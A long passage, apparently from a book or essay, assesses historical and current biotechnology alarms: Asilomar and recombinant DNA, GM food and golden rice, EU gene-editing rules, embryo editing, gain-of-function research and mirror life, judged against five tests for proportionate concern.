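About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and journalists, to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers, and that the strength of the barriers should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and listed a few experiments that nobody should yet attempt.

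| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Putting animal virus DNA, or random pieces of mammal or bird DNA, into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure than outside, weakened bacteria |
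| High | Adding genes that could make a microbe much more harmful | Air locks, showers on leaving, incineration of exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Too dangerous for now | Splicing DNA from highly dangerous germs, or toxin genes | None that the scientists thought adequate |

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Participants realised they could breed strains unable to live outside the laboratory, so an escape would matter much less.

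Berg and colleagues called the risk levels interim and expected experience to move them up or down. They wrote that many of the hazards might turn out "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". They acknowledged that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and that the molecular biologists who did the splicing did not usually study such questions, so they asked for joint research with specialists in bacterial infection. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

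### The Cambridge dispute of 1976

The NIH turned the Asilomar scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976, but these applied only to federally funded researchers. Harvard University wanted to build a moderate-risk laboratory in an old biology building in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The building had long been infested with ants, which was a fair objection because the laboratory had to keep its microbes contained. Two Harvard biologists, the Nobel laureate George Wald and his wife, Ruth Hubbard, opposed the laboratory, while other biologists there defended it.

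Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that the scientists might produce an incurable disease or a monster. In July 1976 the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended. It also set up a review board of eight residents, including a physician, a structural engineer and a businessman who sold heating oil. The board heard scientists from both sides and in January 1977 recommended that the research proceed with some safeguards beyond those of the NIH. The council made the recommendations law the following month.

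Anyone applying Goode's clues for spotting a panic would have noticed the mayor, who in 1977 asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into reports of an orange-eyed creature in a nearby town. But the procedure he helped to start produced a moderate result. The residents had no careers at stake, and they listened to evidence before deciding. Many biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge, and some of their founders have said that clear rules made the city more attractive.

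### Why the NIH relaxed its rules

Several kinds of evidence then weakened the third and fourth steps in the feared route to harm.

For the third step, researchers in Britain had people swallow *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, and found in 1975 that it disappeared from their stools within days. In June 1977, specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ, because causing disease requires many genes working together and K-12 lacked most of them. Roy Curtiss, an American microbiologist who had spent more than a year breeding a weakened strain because he took the danger seriously, had reached a similar conclusion that spring.

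For the fourth step, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH tested the feared outcome directly. They spliced the whole DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* in a high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Mice that ate the bacteria did not catch the virus, and neither did mice injected with bacteria carrying a single copy of its DNA. Two critics, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, replied in *Nature* in 1979 that some other arrangements of the viral DNA had caused infections. They were right, but those infections were much harder to produce than infections with the ordinary virus, so splicing had made the virus less dangerous to mice.

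Another reason was the 1977 discovery that most animal genes contain long interruptions, which animal cells edit out and bacteria cannot. A random piece of human or mouse DNA would therefore seldom make a working protein in *E. coli*.

The NIH loosened its guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Thousands of laboratories later did these experiments on open benches, and no epidemic followed. This is better evidence of safety than the absence of harm under the strict rules, when containment might have prevented an accident.

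### Overreaction or model

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted it and said for decades that the alarm had no basis. The rules did hinder some research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site, where the experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Scientists working with Genentech, a young company in California, succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines treated more leniently. American regulators approved the resulting insulin in 1982, so the rules changed which team succeeded but probably delayed the medicine very little.

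Critics also blame the mix of people at Asilomar. Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, argued that experts in infectious disease would have recognised from the start that the danger was remote. The Falmouth meeting supports his argument, since such experts reached that view there within days. It took place more than two years after Asilomar, though the organisers could have held it first.

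Defenders see the Asilomar conference as a model. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that its guidelines became the basis of the NIH rules still in use, and The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* reports that people generally regard the meeting as a success. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had done countless experiments without a known hazard to public health, and that scientists had gained public trust by raising the problem themselves. He doubted that the same method would work for newer disputes, partly because so many biologists now work for companies. Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined the episode for lessons about AI, since people often cite it as a case of scientists acting before a danger arrived. The conference is a good example of how to organise caution, but it cannot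 show that caution prevents disasters, because there was probably no disaster to prevent.

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The organisers put biological weapons and the social purposes of biotechnology on the agenda, and they invited many more people from outside science than Berg had. The participants drafted a set of appeals, which they called entreaties, on subjects from dangerous pathogens to the use of AI in biology, rather than trying to repeat the agreement of 1975. This reflects how the field has changed. In 1974 a letter in *Science* could reach nearly everyone able to do the experiments, but splicing DNA is now ordinary laboratory work.

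### Is GM food safe to eat?

Farmers began growing GM crops on a large scale in 1996. Most of these crops tolerate a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, or make an insecticide that occurs naturally in the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), and many do both.

Genes can carry a hazard from one food to another. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make better animal feed. Researchers reported in 1996 that the new protein reacted with blood from people with nut allergies, and the company abandoned the product. The case is good evidence for testing each new crop. It doesn't show that inserting genes makes food dangerous in general, since a gene from a harmless source would not have carried the allergy.

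The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published the most thorough review, *Genetically Engineered Crops*, in 2016. A committee of 20 examined more than 900 studies, heard 80 speakers, including prominent critics, and read over 700 public comments. It found no substantiated evidence that GM foods on the market were riskier to health than conventional ones. The committee reviewed animal feeding trials and compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they ate very little. It found no increase in cancer, kidney disease, obesity, coeliac disease or autism in North America, relative to western Europe, that matched the arrival of GM crops.

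The committee acknowledged that such comparisons can miss a small increase in a common illness, and nobody has followed large groups of people with known diets for decades. The evidence is therefore stronger against the disaster that many opponents feared than against smaller harms.

The committee's findings on yield supported neither side's slogans. Insect-resistant crops had reduced losses where pests were common, but the national yields of American corn, cotton and soybeans had not risen noticeably faster since farmers adopted GM varieties. A 2018 analysis by Elisa Pellegrino and colleagues was more favourable to GM corn. It combined field studies from 1996 to 2016 and found yields 5.6 to 24.5 per cent higher than those of comparable non-GM corn. The GM grain also contained about 29 per cent less of the poisons that moulds produce, probably because insects had left fewer wounds where mould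 could enter.

#### The Séralini rat study

The best-known evidence of harm came from a two-year study of 200 rats by the French molecular biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues. *Food and Chemical Toxicology* published it in September 2012, with photographs of rats with large tumours. Some groups ate NK603, a corn that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate, and others drank water containing the weedkiller. In one treated group, seven of ten females died early, compared with two of ten in the control group.

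Those numbers are too small to support the conclusion. If diet made no difference, two groups of ten would still differ by that much about 7 per cent of the time, and this was the most extreme of nine treated groups. International guidelines for cancer studies call for at least 50 animals of each sex per group. Séralini also used Sprague-Dawley rats, which often develop tumours in old age whatever they eat. Larger doses did not consistently do more harm.

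Reporters who wanted early access had to promise not to consult other scientists before publication, so the first stories contained no independent criticism. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013, saying that the results were inconclusive but that it had found no sign of fraud. Another journal republished it in 2014.

In a better test funded by the European Union, Pablo Steinberg and colleagues fed the same type of corn to rats for two years, with 50 of each sex per group in the cancer study, and reported in 2019 that they had found no adverse effects. Kenya had banned imports of GM food in November 2012, within weeks of Séralini's paper, and did not lift the ban until 2022.

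### Resistant weeds and control of the seed market

Critics also warned that weeds would adapt to glyphosate. When farmers spray one chemical on the same fields every year, the rare weeds that survive it leave the most seed. By the early 1990s weeds had evolved resistance to many older herbicides, and in 1996 Australian researchers found ryegrass that was resistant to glyphosate. But in 1997 scientists at Monsanto, which sold both glyphosate and the crops that tolerate it, argued in the journal *Weed Technology* that resistance to glyphosate was unlikely because it had been so hard to produce in the laboratory.

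More than 50 weed species worldwide now have populations resistant to glyphosate. In 2005 scientists confirmed resistance in Georgia in Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing weed that can choke a cotton field. The National Academies committee called resistant weeds a major agronomic problem. Many farmers responded by spraying older herbicides such as dicamba on crops modified to tolerate them. In 2017 dicamba drifted onto neighbouring farms and damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of soybeans.

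Modified crops contributed to glyphosate resistance in weeds by making it profitable for farmers to rely on that herbicide alone, as critics had predicted. The inserted gene did not cause the resistance directly. Weeds also become resistant when farmers spray conventional crops with a single herbicide, and rotating chemicals can delay this.

The fear that a few companies would control the seed supply was also partly justified. In a 2023 report, the US Department of Agriculture found that two companies, Bayer and Corteva, sold more than half of American corn, soybean and cotton seed. Between 1990 and 2020, the price of seed for crops grown mostly in GM form rose by 463 per cent, while crop prices rose by 56 per cent. Some of that increase paid for improvements, such as traits that lowered insecticide bills. Mergers and patents explain the concentration better than the biology, so competition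 rules could address it without restricting the technology.

### Golden rice and the cost of delay

Golden rice contains genes from corn and a soil bacterium that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. According to World Health Organization figures cited in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*, vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

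Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim estimated in 2006 that India lost 2.3 million years of healthy life annually to vitamin A deficiency. They estimated that golden rice would prevent 59 per cent of that loss (about 1.4 million years) if the grain were rich in beta-carotene and people ate it widely, or 9 per cent (about 0.2 million years) under pessimistic assumptions.

In 2014, Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman used an option-value model to estimate the effects of the delay in approving golden rice. They assumed that the rice had been available since the early 2000s and that governments held it back because they believed approval had hidden costs. In India, those perceived costs would have had to be at least $199 million a year to justify waiting. They calculated that India lost 1.4 million life-years over about a decade because of the delay.

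The estimate of 1.4 million life-years lost to the delay by 2012 depends most on the starting date. The first golden rice, announced in 2000, contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and a version with up to 37 micrograms followed in 2005. In 2014 the rice's developers reported that the leading version yielded less than comparable local varieties in field trials. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued from such evidence that breeding problems had delayed the rice more than activists had. If farmers could not have had a good variety until 2010, the same method would give a loss of roughly 0.3 million life-years by 2012.

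The benefit per child is also uncertain. Earlier trials suggested that vitamin A supplements cut child deaths by nearly a quarter. DEVTA, a trial of about a million Indian children published in 2013, found a reduction of only 4 per cent, which could have been chance. Other researchers doubted that all the children in DEVTA had received their doses. Since child deaths make up most of the loss in the Indian estimates, a weaker effect would lower those estimates sharply.

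#### The Philippine court case

The Philippines is a clearer case of delay through opposition, because regulators there had finished their review. In July 2021 it became the first country to approve golden rice for planting. *From potential to progress* (2023), published by the Genetic Literacy Project, a group that favours biotechnology, describes a first harvest of more than 100 tons from 17 sites in 2022. The developer planned to supply 10 per cent of the country's rice by 2027 and to reach every household at risk of vitamin A deficiency.

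Greenpeace, the farmer and scientist network MASIPAG, and others went to court in October 2022. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit and halted commercial planting of golden rice and of an eggplant that makes its own insecticide. PhilRice, the government institute that developed the rice, asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the ban was still in force in December 2025 while the Supreme Court reviewed it. No final judgment was found as of early October 2026.

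The appeal judges relied on the Rio Declaration's phrase "full scientific certainty". But the Rio rule applies only where there is a threat of serious or permanent damage, and the judges treated disagreement among scientists as that threat. Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024) criticises the ruling on similar grounds. The court will allow planting once the agencies submit proof of safety, but its order doesn't say what proof would be enough, so it could last indefinitely. Filipino farmers grow GM corn on 741,000 hectares, so the country accepts a crop that mainly saves farmers money while restricting one that may save children's sight.

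Some of the opposition has little to do with safety. In June 2026 MASIPAG criticized another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, which regulators had approved that April. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* quotes an officer of the network who feared that corporations would own farmers' seed. But public institutes developed this rice, and the inventors of golden rice donated their technology. He also argued that poverty causes malnutrition and that governments should tackle poverty directly. That is a reasonable view about priorities, though a family could benefit from both poverty relief and enriched rice.

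Supporters of golden rice have interests too. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day event on crop biotechnology for members of the Philippine judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court. ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops, organised it with CropLife Philippines, an industry association, while the golden rice case was before that court. It would be better for judges to hear from scientists whom neither side had chosen.

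### Europe's new rules on gene-edited plants

European law has long treated GM crops as a special danger. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the strict rules for GM crops also covered gene-edited plants, even those with a small change that ordinary breeding could have produced. Legislators partly reversed this on 17 June 2026, when the European Parliament adopted a regulation on "new genomic techniques" by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *European Parliament adopts deregulation rules and rejects seed patent amendments* (2026).

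The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains the law's two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number and type of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Once officials verify this, the law treats them like conventional plants, although seed bags must carry a label and a public database will list the varieties. NGT-2 plants have larger or more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and full labelling. Organic farmers may not use either kind.

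Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter the lighter category, however small the change. This exclusion fits the record fairly well, because resistant weeds are the environmental concern with the best evidence. The organic ban reflects what organic farmers and their customers want rather than evidence of harm.

Patents remain in dispute. Parliament rejected amendments to restrict them, and IFOAM, the organic farming federation, warns that companies could gain control of plant breeding. Shaw (2026) explains in *European Parliament Approves NGT Regulation* that applicants for NGT-1 status must disclose the relevant patents they know of. The European Commission has promised that, within a year of the law's entry into force, it will study how patents affect seed supply. The rules will apply two years after entry into force, in the summer of 2028 at the earliest.

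### The five tests on these alarms

The table applies the five tests to three separate warnings, because a single verdict on "genetic engineering" would hide the differences between them.

| Test | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | GM food is unsafe to eat | Weeds will become resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of similar alarms | Mixed: laboratory infections were common, but not from this strain | Weak: new crop varieties have rarely harmed people who ate them | Strong: weeds had beaten earlier herbicides |
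| Response to facts | Good: the rules loosened as results came in | Poor: many opponents in surveys want a ban whatever the risk | Good: field counts could settle it |
| Source of the warning | Scientists who wanted to do the experiments | Mostly campaign groups, with seed companies on the other side | Weed scientists, with the seller offering reassurance |
| Route to harm | First steps observed, later ones conjectured and then tested | Known for particular proteins, not for GM food as a whole | Every step observed |
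| Severity against cost | Possibly permanent harm against a pause of seven months | Sellers can withdraw a bad product; a ban may cost lives | Hard to reverse; rotating herbicides costs little |
| Verdict | Proportionate concern | Technology panic, though testing each product is justified | Missed warning |

The scientists of 1974 reasoned well about a danger that turned out to be small. A microbe that spread could have been impossible to recall, the pause was short, and experiments could provide an answer, so all three conditions for option value held. They also stated what they didn't know and designed the rules to be revised. Their main mistake was to consult too few people who studied infections. If polyoma had spread easily from bacteria to mice, the letter would now look prophetic, even though its signatories would have known no more when they wrote it.

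It was panic to keep demanding a general ban on GM food after evidence of its safety had accumulated. Asking for tests in 1996 was sensible, because tests had just found a Brazil nut allergen in an engineered soybean. Feeding trials cannot settle the concern of Taleb and colleagues that a fault could spread through the whole food supply.

Golden rice shows how much the fifth test can depend on who stands to lose. The Philippine ban is most likely to hurt small children in poor households, who had no part in the lawsuit. A limited planting in the provinces with the worst vitamin A deficiency, combined with blood tests and monitoring of neighbouring fields, would have produced the evidence the judges said was missing.

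## Embryo editing, engineered pathogens and mirror life

A seed company can withdraw a bad variety of corn, but nobody can remove an edited gene from every cell of a child, recall a virus that has escaped from a laboratory, or clear a new microbe from the world's soil. Since the harm in all three cases could be permanent, people mostly argue about how likely that harm is and what they would give up to avoid it.

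### Editing human embryos

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. Foong (2025), in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, recounts that He claimed to have made the girls, Lulu and Nana, resistant to HIV. He had targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. People born without a working copy of the gene rarely catch HIV. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, after the birth of a third edited child.

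The experiment offered the girls very little medical benefit. Their father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm before fertilisation. He Jiankui's own data showed that he had created new variants of the gene instead of the natural protective one, and that one twin still had a normal copy. Nobody knows whether either girl is resistant to HIV.

CRISPR sometimes cuts DNA at the wrong place, an error called an off-target edit, and it can also damage DNA at the intended place. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University reported that human embryos often lost part or all of a chromosome after CRISPR cut a faulty gene on it. An embryo may also divide before the editing is finished, so that only some of its cells carry the change. This is called mosaicism, and it is hard to detect because a clinic can remove only a few cells for testing. If a fifth of an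 embryo's cells carry a dangerous error and an embryologist tests five at random, the chance that all five look normal is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

#### The call for a ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 three bodies from the gene therapy field called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing, meaning changes that pass to later generations. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies as well as scientists. ISCT (2025) gave three reasons: too little evidence of safety, few cases that need the technique while other therapies advance, and no worldwide agreement on the ethics. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force. Much of the world, including the United States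 and most of Europe, already prohibits the practice.

These bodies know the technology well, but they may want distance from embryo editing to protect other treatments. A scandal over a damaged baby could set back treatments that change only a patient's own cells, such as the CRISPR therapy for sickle cell anaemia. Still, the faults that independent laboratories have measured in embryo editing are reason for concern whatever these bodies' motives.

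Several start-ups want to go ahead with heritable editing. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised nearly $30 million to research it, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, said it would not proceed unless the research showed editing was safe. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, also wants to correct inherited diseases in embryos. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), the three bodies objected to commercial efforts to "normalize" the practice and to claims that the technology is ready.

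Newer tools may remove some of the faults, such as base editors, which change a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. But a June 2026 headline in *Chemical & Engineering News*, listed on ISCT's news page, described one result as "Base editing in human embryos fixes some mutations and creates others".

#### The case for allowing it

Families with an inherited disease have the strongest reason to want embryo editing. In Noema's *The Humility Of Bioscientists* (2026), Jennifer Doudna describes the appeal of correcting a gene once instead of repeating in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and embryo selection in every generation. She accepts that there could be a case for this, but says scientists do not understand how CRISPR works in embryos well enough to justify the risk.

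Selection already helps most of these families. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive disease gene, each embryo has a one in four chance of being affected, and the chance that all five embryos in a group of five are affected is about 1 in 1,000. If one parent has a single copy of a dominant disease gene, such as the one for Huntington's, that chance is 1 in 32. Selection cannot help when every embryo would inherit the disease, for instance when both parents have cystic fibrosis. Such couples are rare, which is why the societies see few uses for editing. But many IVF patients produce only one or two usable embryos, and selection often leaves them with no unaffected embryo.

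A more ambitious argument concerns common diseases. Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated in *Nature* in 2025 that changing a fairly small number of variants could in theory greatly reduce a person's risk of heart disease, diabetes or Alzheimer's disease. They expected such editing to become feasible within three decades. The benefit would be much larger than for rare diseases, but scientists would also be acting on much less knowledge. Craig Venter, who helped sequence the human genome, told Noema that scientists still know less than 1 per cent of how its genes work. He gave the example of manic depression, which some people think is linked to creativity, so deleting its causes might also remove something valuable.

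#### Safety and inheritance

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee objected to inheritable change itself. UN News (2015) quotes the committee's warning that editing descendants' genes would "jeopardize the inherent and therefore equal dignity of all human beings and renew eugenics". The committee welcomed gene therapy for patients, so it did not fear the technology in general. Its objection, like Habermas's to designing children, would apply even if editing were perfectly safe.

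There are moral replies to the objection that embryo editing makes inheritable changes. Every child is born with several dozen new mutations that neither parent had, so inheritable change is not new. Choosing the change is new, but parents already make permanent choices for their children, including which embryo to implant. Correcting a disease gene to the version most people have also differs from enhancement, the subject of the reversal test. These replies are weaker against the worry about eugenics, because a clinic that can correct a disease gene can usually change other genes as well.

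The moratorium combines the two kinds of objection, so it is hard to know when it should end. Research on embryos can show whether off-target edits and mosaicism have become rare, but it can't produce worldwide agreement on ethics, which countries have never reached on abortion or IVF either. Fifteen months after the first call, Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, asked for at least ten more years, so the end date is already moving.

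Safety research also cannot rule out all serious harm. Even if 300 edited children were all healthy, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 100, by the statistical rule of three, and some harms might appear only in old age or in grandchildren. The final evidence can come only from edited children, who could not have consented to provide it. A family could reasonably accept that risk if all its embryos would inherit a fatal disease, but has little reason to if it could select an unaffected embryo instead.

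### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely passes from one person to another, but more than half of the patients with confirmed infections had died. Work that gives a germ a new ability is called gain-of-function research.

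In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out details. The next month, flu researchers voluntarily paused the work, and the pause ended up lasting a year. The board changed its mind after reading revised manuscripts, and both papers came out in 2012.

In 2014 staff at federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and others found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, after these incidents, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

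#### How likely is an escape?

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that a laboratory infection would start a pandemic. High-security laboratories in the United States had recorded about two staff infections a year for every 1,000 laboratories, and Lipsitch and Inglesby gave an infected worker a 5 to 60 per cent chance of starting an outbreak that nobody could contain. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, so at the higher probability the expected loss is between 2,000 and 1.4 million lives per laboratory per year.

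Fouchier answered in 2015 with a calculation for his own laboratory. He assigned each safeguard, such as protective equipment, vaccination and quarantine, a factor by which it cut the risk, then multiplied the factors. The result was about one outbreak in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby probably overstated the risk from the best laboratories, because the infections they used to calculate their rate involved other germs and often fewer precautions than Fouchier's. But Fouchier's multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and a hurried or badly trained team may neglect several at once. If there is a 1 per cent chance that his analysis is flawed and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower probability is right, the risk is at least one in a million a year, about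 33,000 times his figure.

Past accidents also make his figure hard to accept. SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing escape infected nine people and killed one. A flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, and for that reason many specialists believe it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. None of these viruses came from gain-of-function work, so they are evidence that germs get out, but not of how often an altered one would spread.

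#### What the work produced

The 2011 experiments showed that H5N1 could become airborne in mammals, which some virologists had doubted. The experiments also identified genetic changes for surveillance teams to look for in samples from birds and people. In 2014 Stacey Schultz-Cherry and colleagues, who help choose the viruses used to make flu vaccines, wrote that such results helped them choose.

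Critics answer that the same change can have different effects in different strains, that most outbreaks among birds go unsampled, and that manufacturers can make vaccines without such experiments. The benefit so far is real but small, since nobody has shown that the work prevented or shortened a pandemic. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, the work would have to save at least 200 lives per laboratory-year to be justified. By Fouchier's figures, the expected loss is about one life in 24 years, even if a pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, so almost any benefit would justify it.

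#### The executive order and the 2026 ban

A stricter review system for gain-of-function research was due to begin on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered its science office, by executive order, to revise or replace that system within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In September, Britschgi (2025) reported in the magazine *Reason* that officials had missed their deadlines. He also noted that Jay Bhattacharya, the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had blamed gain-of-function research for the virus that caused Covid-19. Scientists still dispute where that virus came from, so two of the officials responsible for the rules had taken a side on an open question.

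The new rules appeared on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defines this research by its results, whereas earlier rules relied on lists of germs. A project falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results, such as a germ that is more harmful, spreads more easily or resists treatment, and if it could also seriously damage society. Projects that might have such a result go to one independent review body for the whole government. Scientists must state in writing whether their work qualifies, and those who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

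The funding ban does not stop privately funded work, and stopping it would take new legislation. But institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences must report any such work to their funding agency every year. The ban also does not cover purely computational research, unless a foreign institution or person on a government list takes part.

Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and thinks it covers experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. He writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky virology. Infectious disease specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that limiting carefully regulated work could leave the country less ready for the next outbreak. How much the ban limits such work will depend on how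 reviewers read the definition. Changing which hosts a virus can infect is one of the seven results, and vaccine researchers sometimes do that for harmless reasons.

The policy is unclear on this point. Its opening passage rejects the most dangerous research "in any circumstance", but according to a footnote, reviewers should weigh the contribution some research makes to medicines and vaccines. The policy also gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that projects NIH suspended in 2025 stay suspended until the agencies finish the guidance.

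Officials must review the policy at least every four years, which is better than an open-ended ban. But they have not said what evidence would lead them to loosen it, or funded a study of how often laboratory accidents happen. An accurate count would cost little and would do more than further argument to narrow the disagreement between Lipsitch and Fouchier.

### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms.

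In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror organism. They included two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to build one. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had given up her own attempt at a mirror cell, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) write in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that most of them were sceptical of the risks at first. They published a 299-page technical report alongside the article and asked other experts to look for mistakes.

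Their route to harm has five main steps.

| Step | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a mirror bacterium | Chemists can make mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, but nobody has made even an ordinary living cell from non-living parts | Conjectured |
| It grows outside the laboratory | Some ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness | Inferred |
| Immune systems fail to stop it | Mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies | Inferred |
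| Viruses and predators fail to keep it in check | Viruses that attack bacteria have to fit their molecules | Inferred |
| It spreads worldwide and kills many kinds of animals and plants | Some invasive species spread unchecked when they have few enemies | Conjectured |

Adamala and colleagues expected the first step to take at least a decade. James Smith, another member of the group, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. Few organisations could spend that much unnoticed, which makes a ban easier to enforce now than it may be later. The group doubts that safeguards would be enough. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a chemical not found in nature, but it might evolve to survive without the chemical, or someone else could build a version that doesn't need it.

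#### Replies to the warning

Cara (2026) asked several scientists for their views in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, replied that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable or stable outside controlled conditions, and that much of the concern is speculative. Another expert did not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making mirror life. That is a reason to think there is time, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if somebody succeeded.

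*Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* raises a more specific objection, about immunity. Some ordinary bacteria already carry right-handed amino acids in their outer coats, and a vaccine made from such material has produced useful antibodies, so the paper describes the mammalian immune system as "not completely defenseless". But the stronger antibody response, which needs help from other immune cells, probably would not work, because those cells recognize an invader's proteins only after they have been cut into pieces. This partial defense lowers the chance of the third step but does not eliminate it.

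Others think the discussion has neglected the benefits. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, an account of two Japanese symposia, lists new drugs, long-lasting antibodies and mirror silk. Adamala and colleagues answer that chemists can make such molecules without a living mirror organism. Their argument is persuasive for medicines, since the dialysis drug etelcalcetide consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids and is made without one. A mirror bacterium might still make some products more cheaply.

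#### Checking a warning about something that does not exist

The biologists of 1974 could test their fears by feeding altered bacteria to mice. The equivalent test for mirror life would require creating the dangerous organism, but researchers can study the separate steps safely. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria, explains that an ordinary bacterium among mirror-image nutrients faces the same mismatch as a mirror bacterium among ordinary ones. If ordinary bacteria cannot adapt to mirror-image nutrients, then mirror bacteria growing on ordinary ones becomes much less likely, as do the later steps that depend on that growth. Immunologists can also expose immune cells to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

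Some of this work has begun. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* used computer models to test how well existing antibiotics would attach to mirror versions of the molecules they attack. In the simulations, the antibiotics attached less well to the mirror versions, as predicted in the warning.

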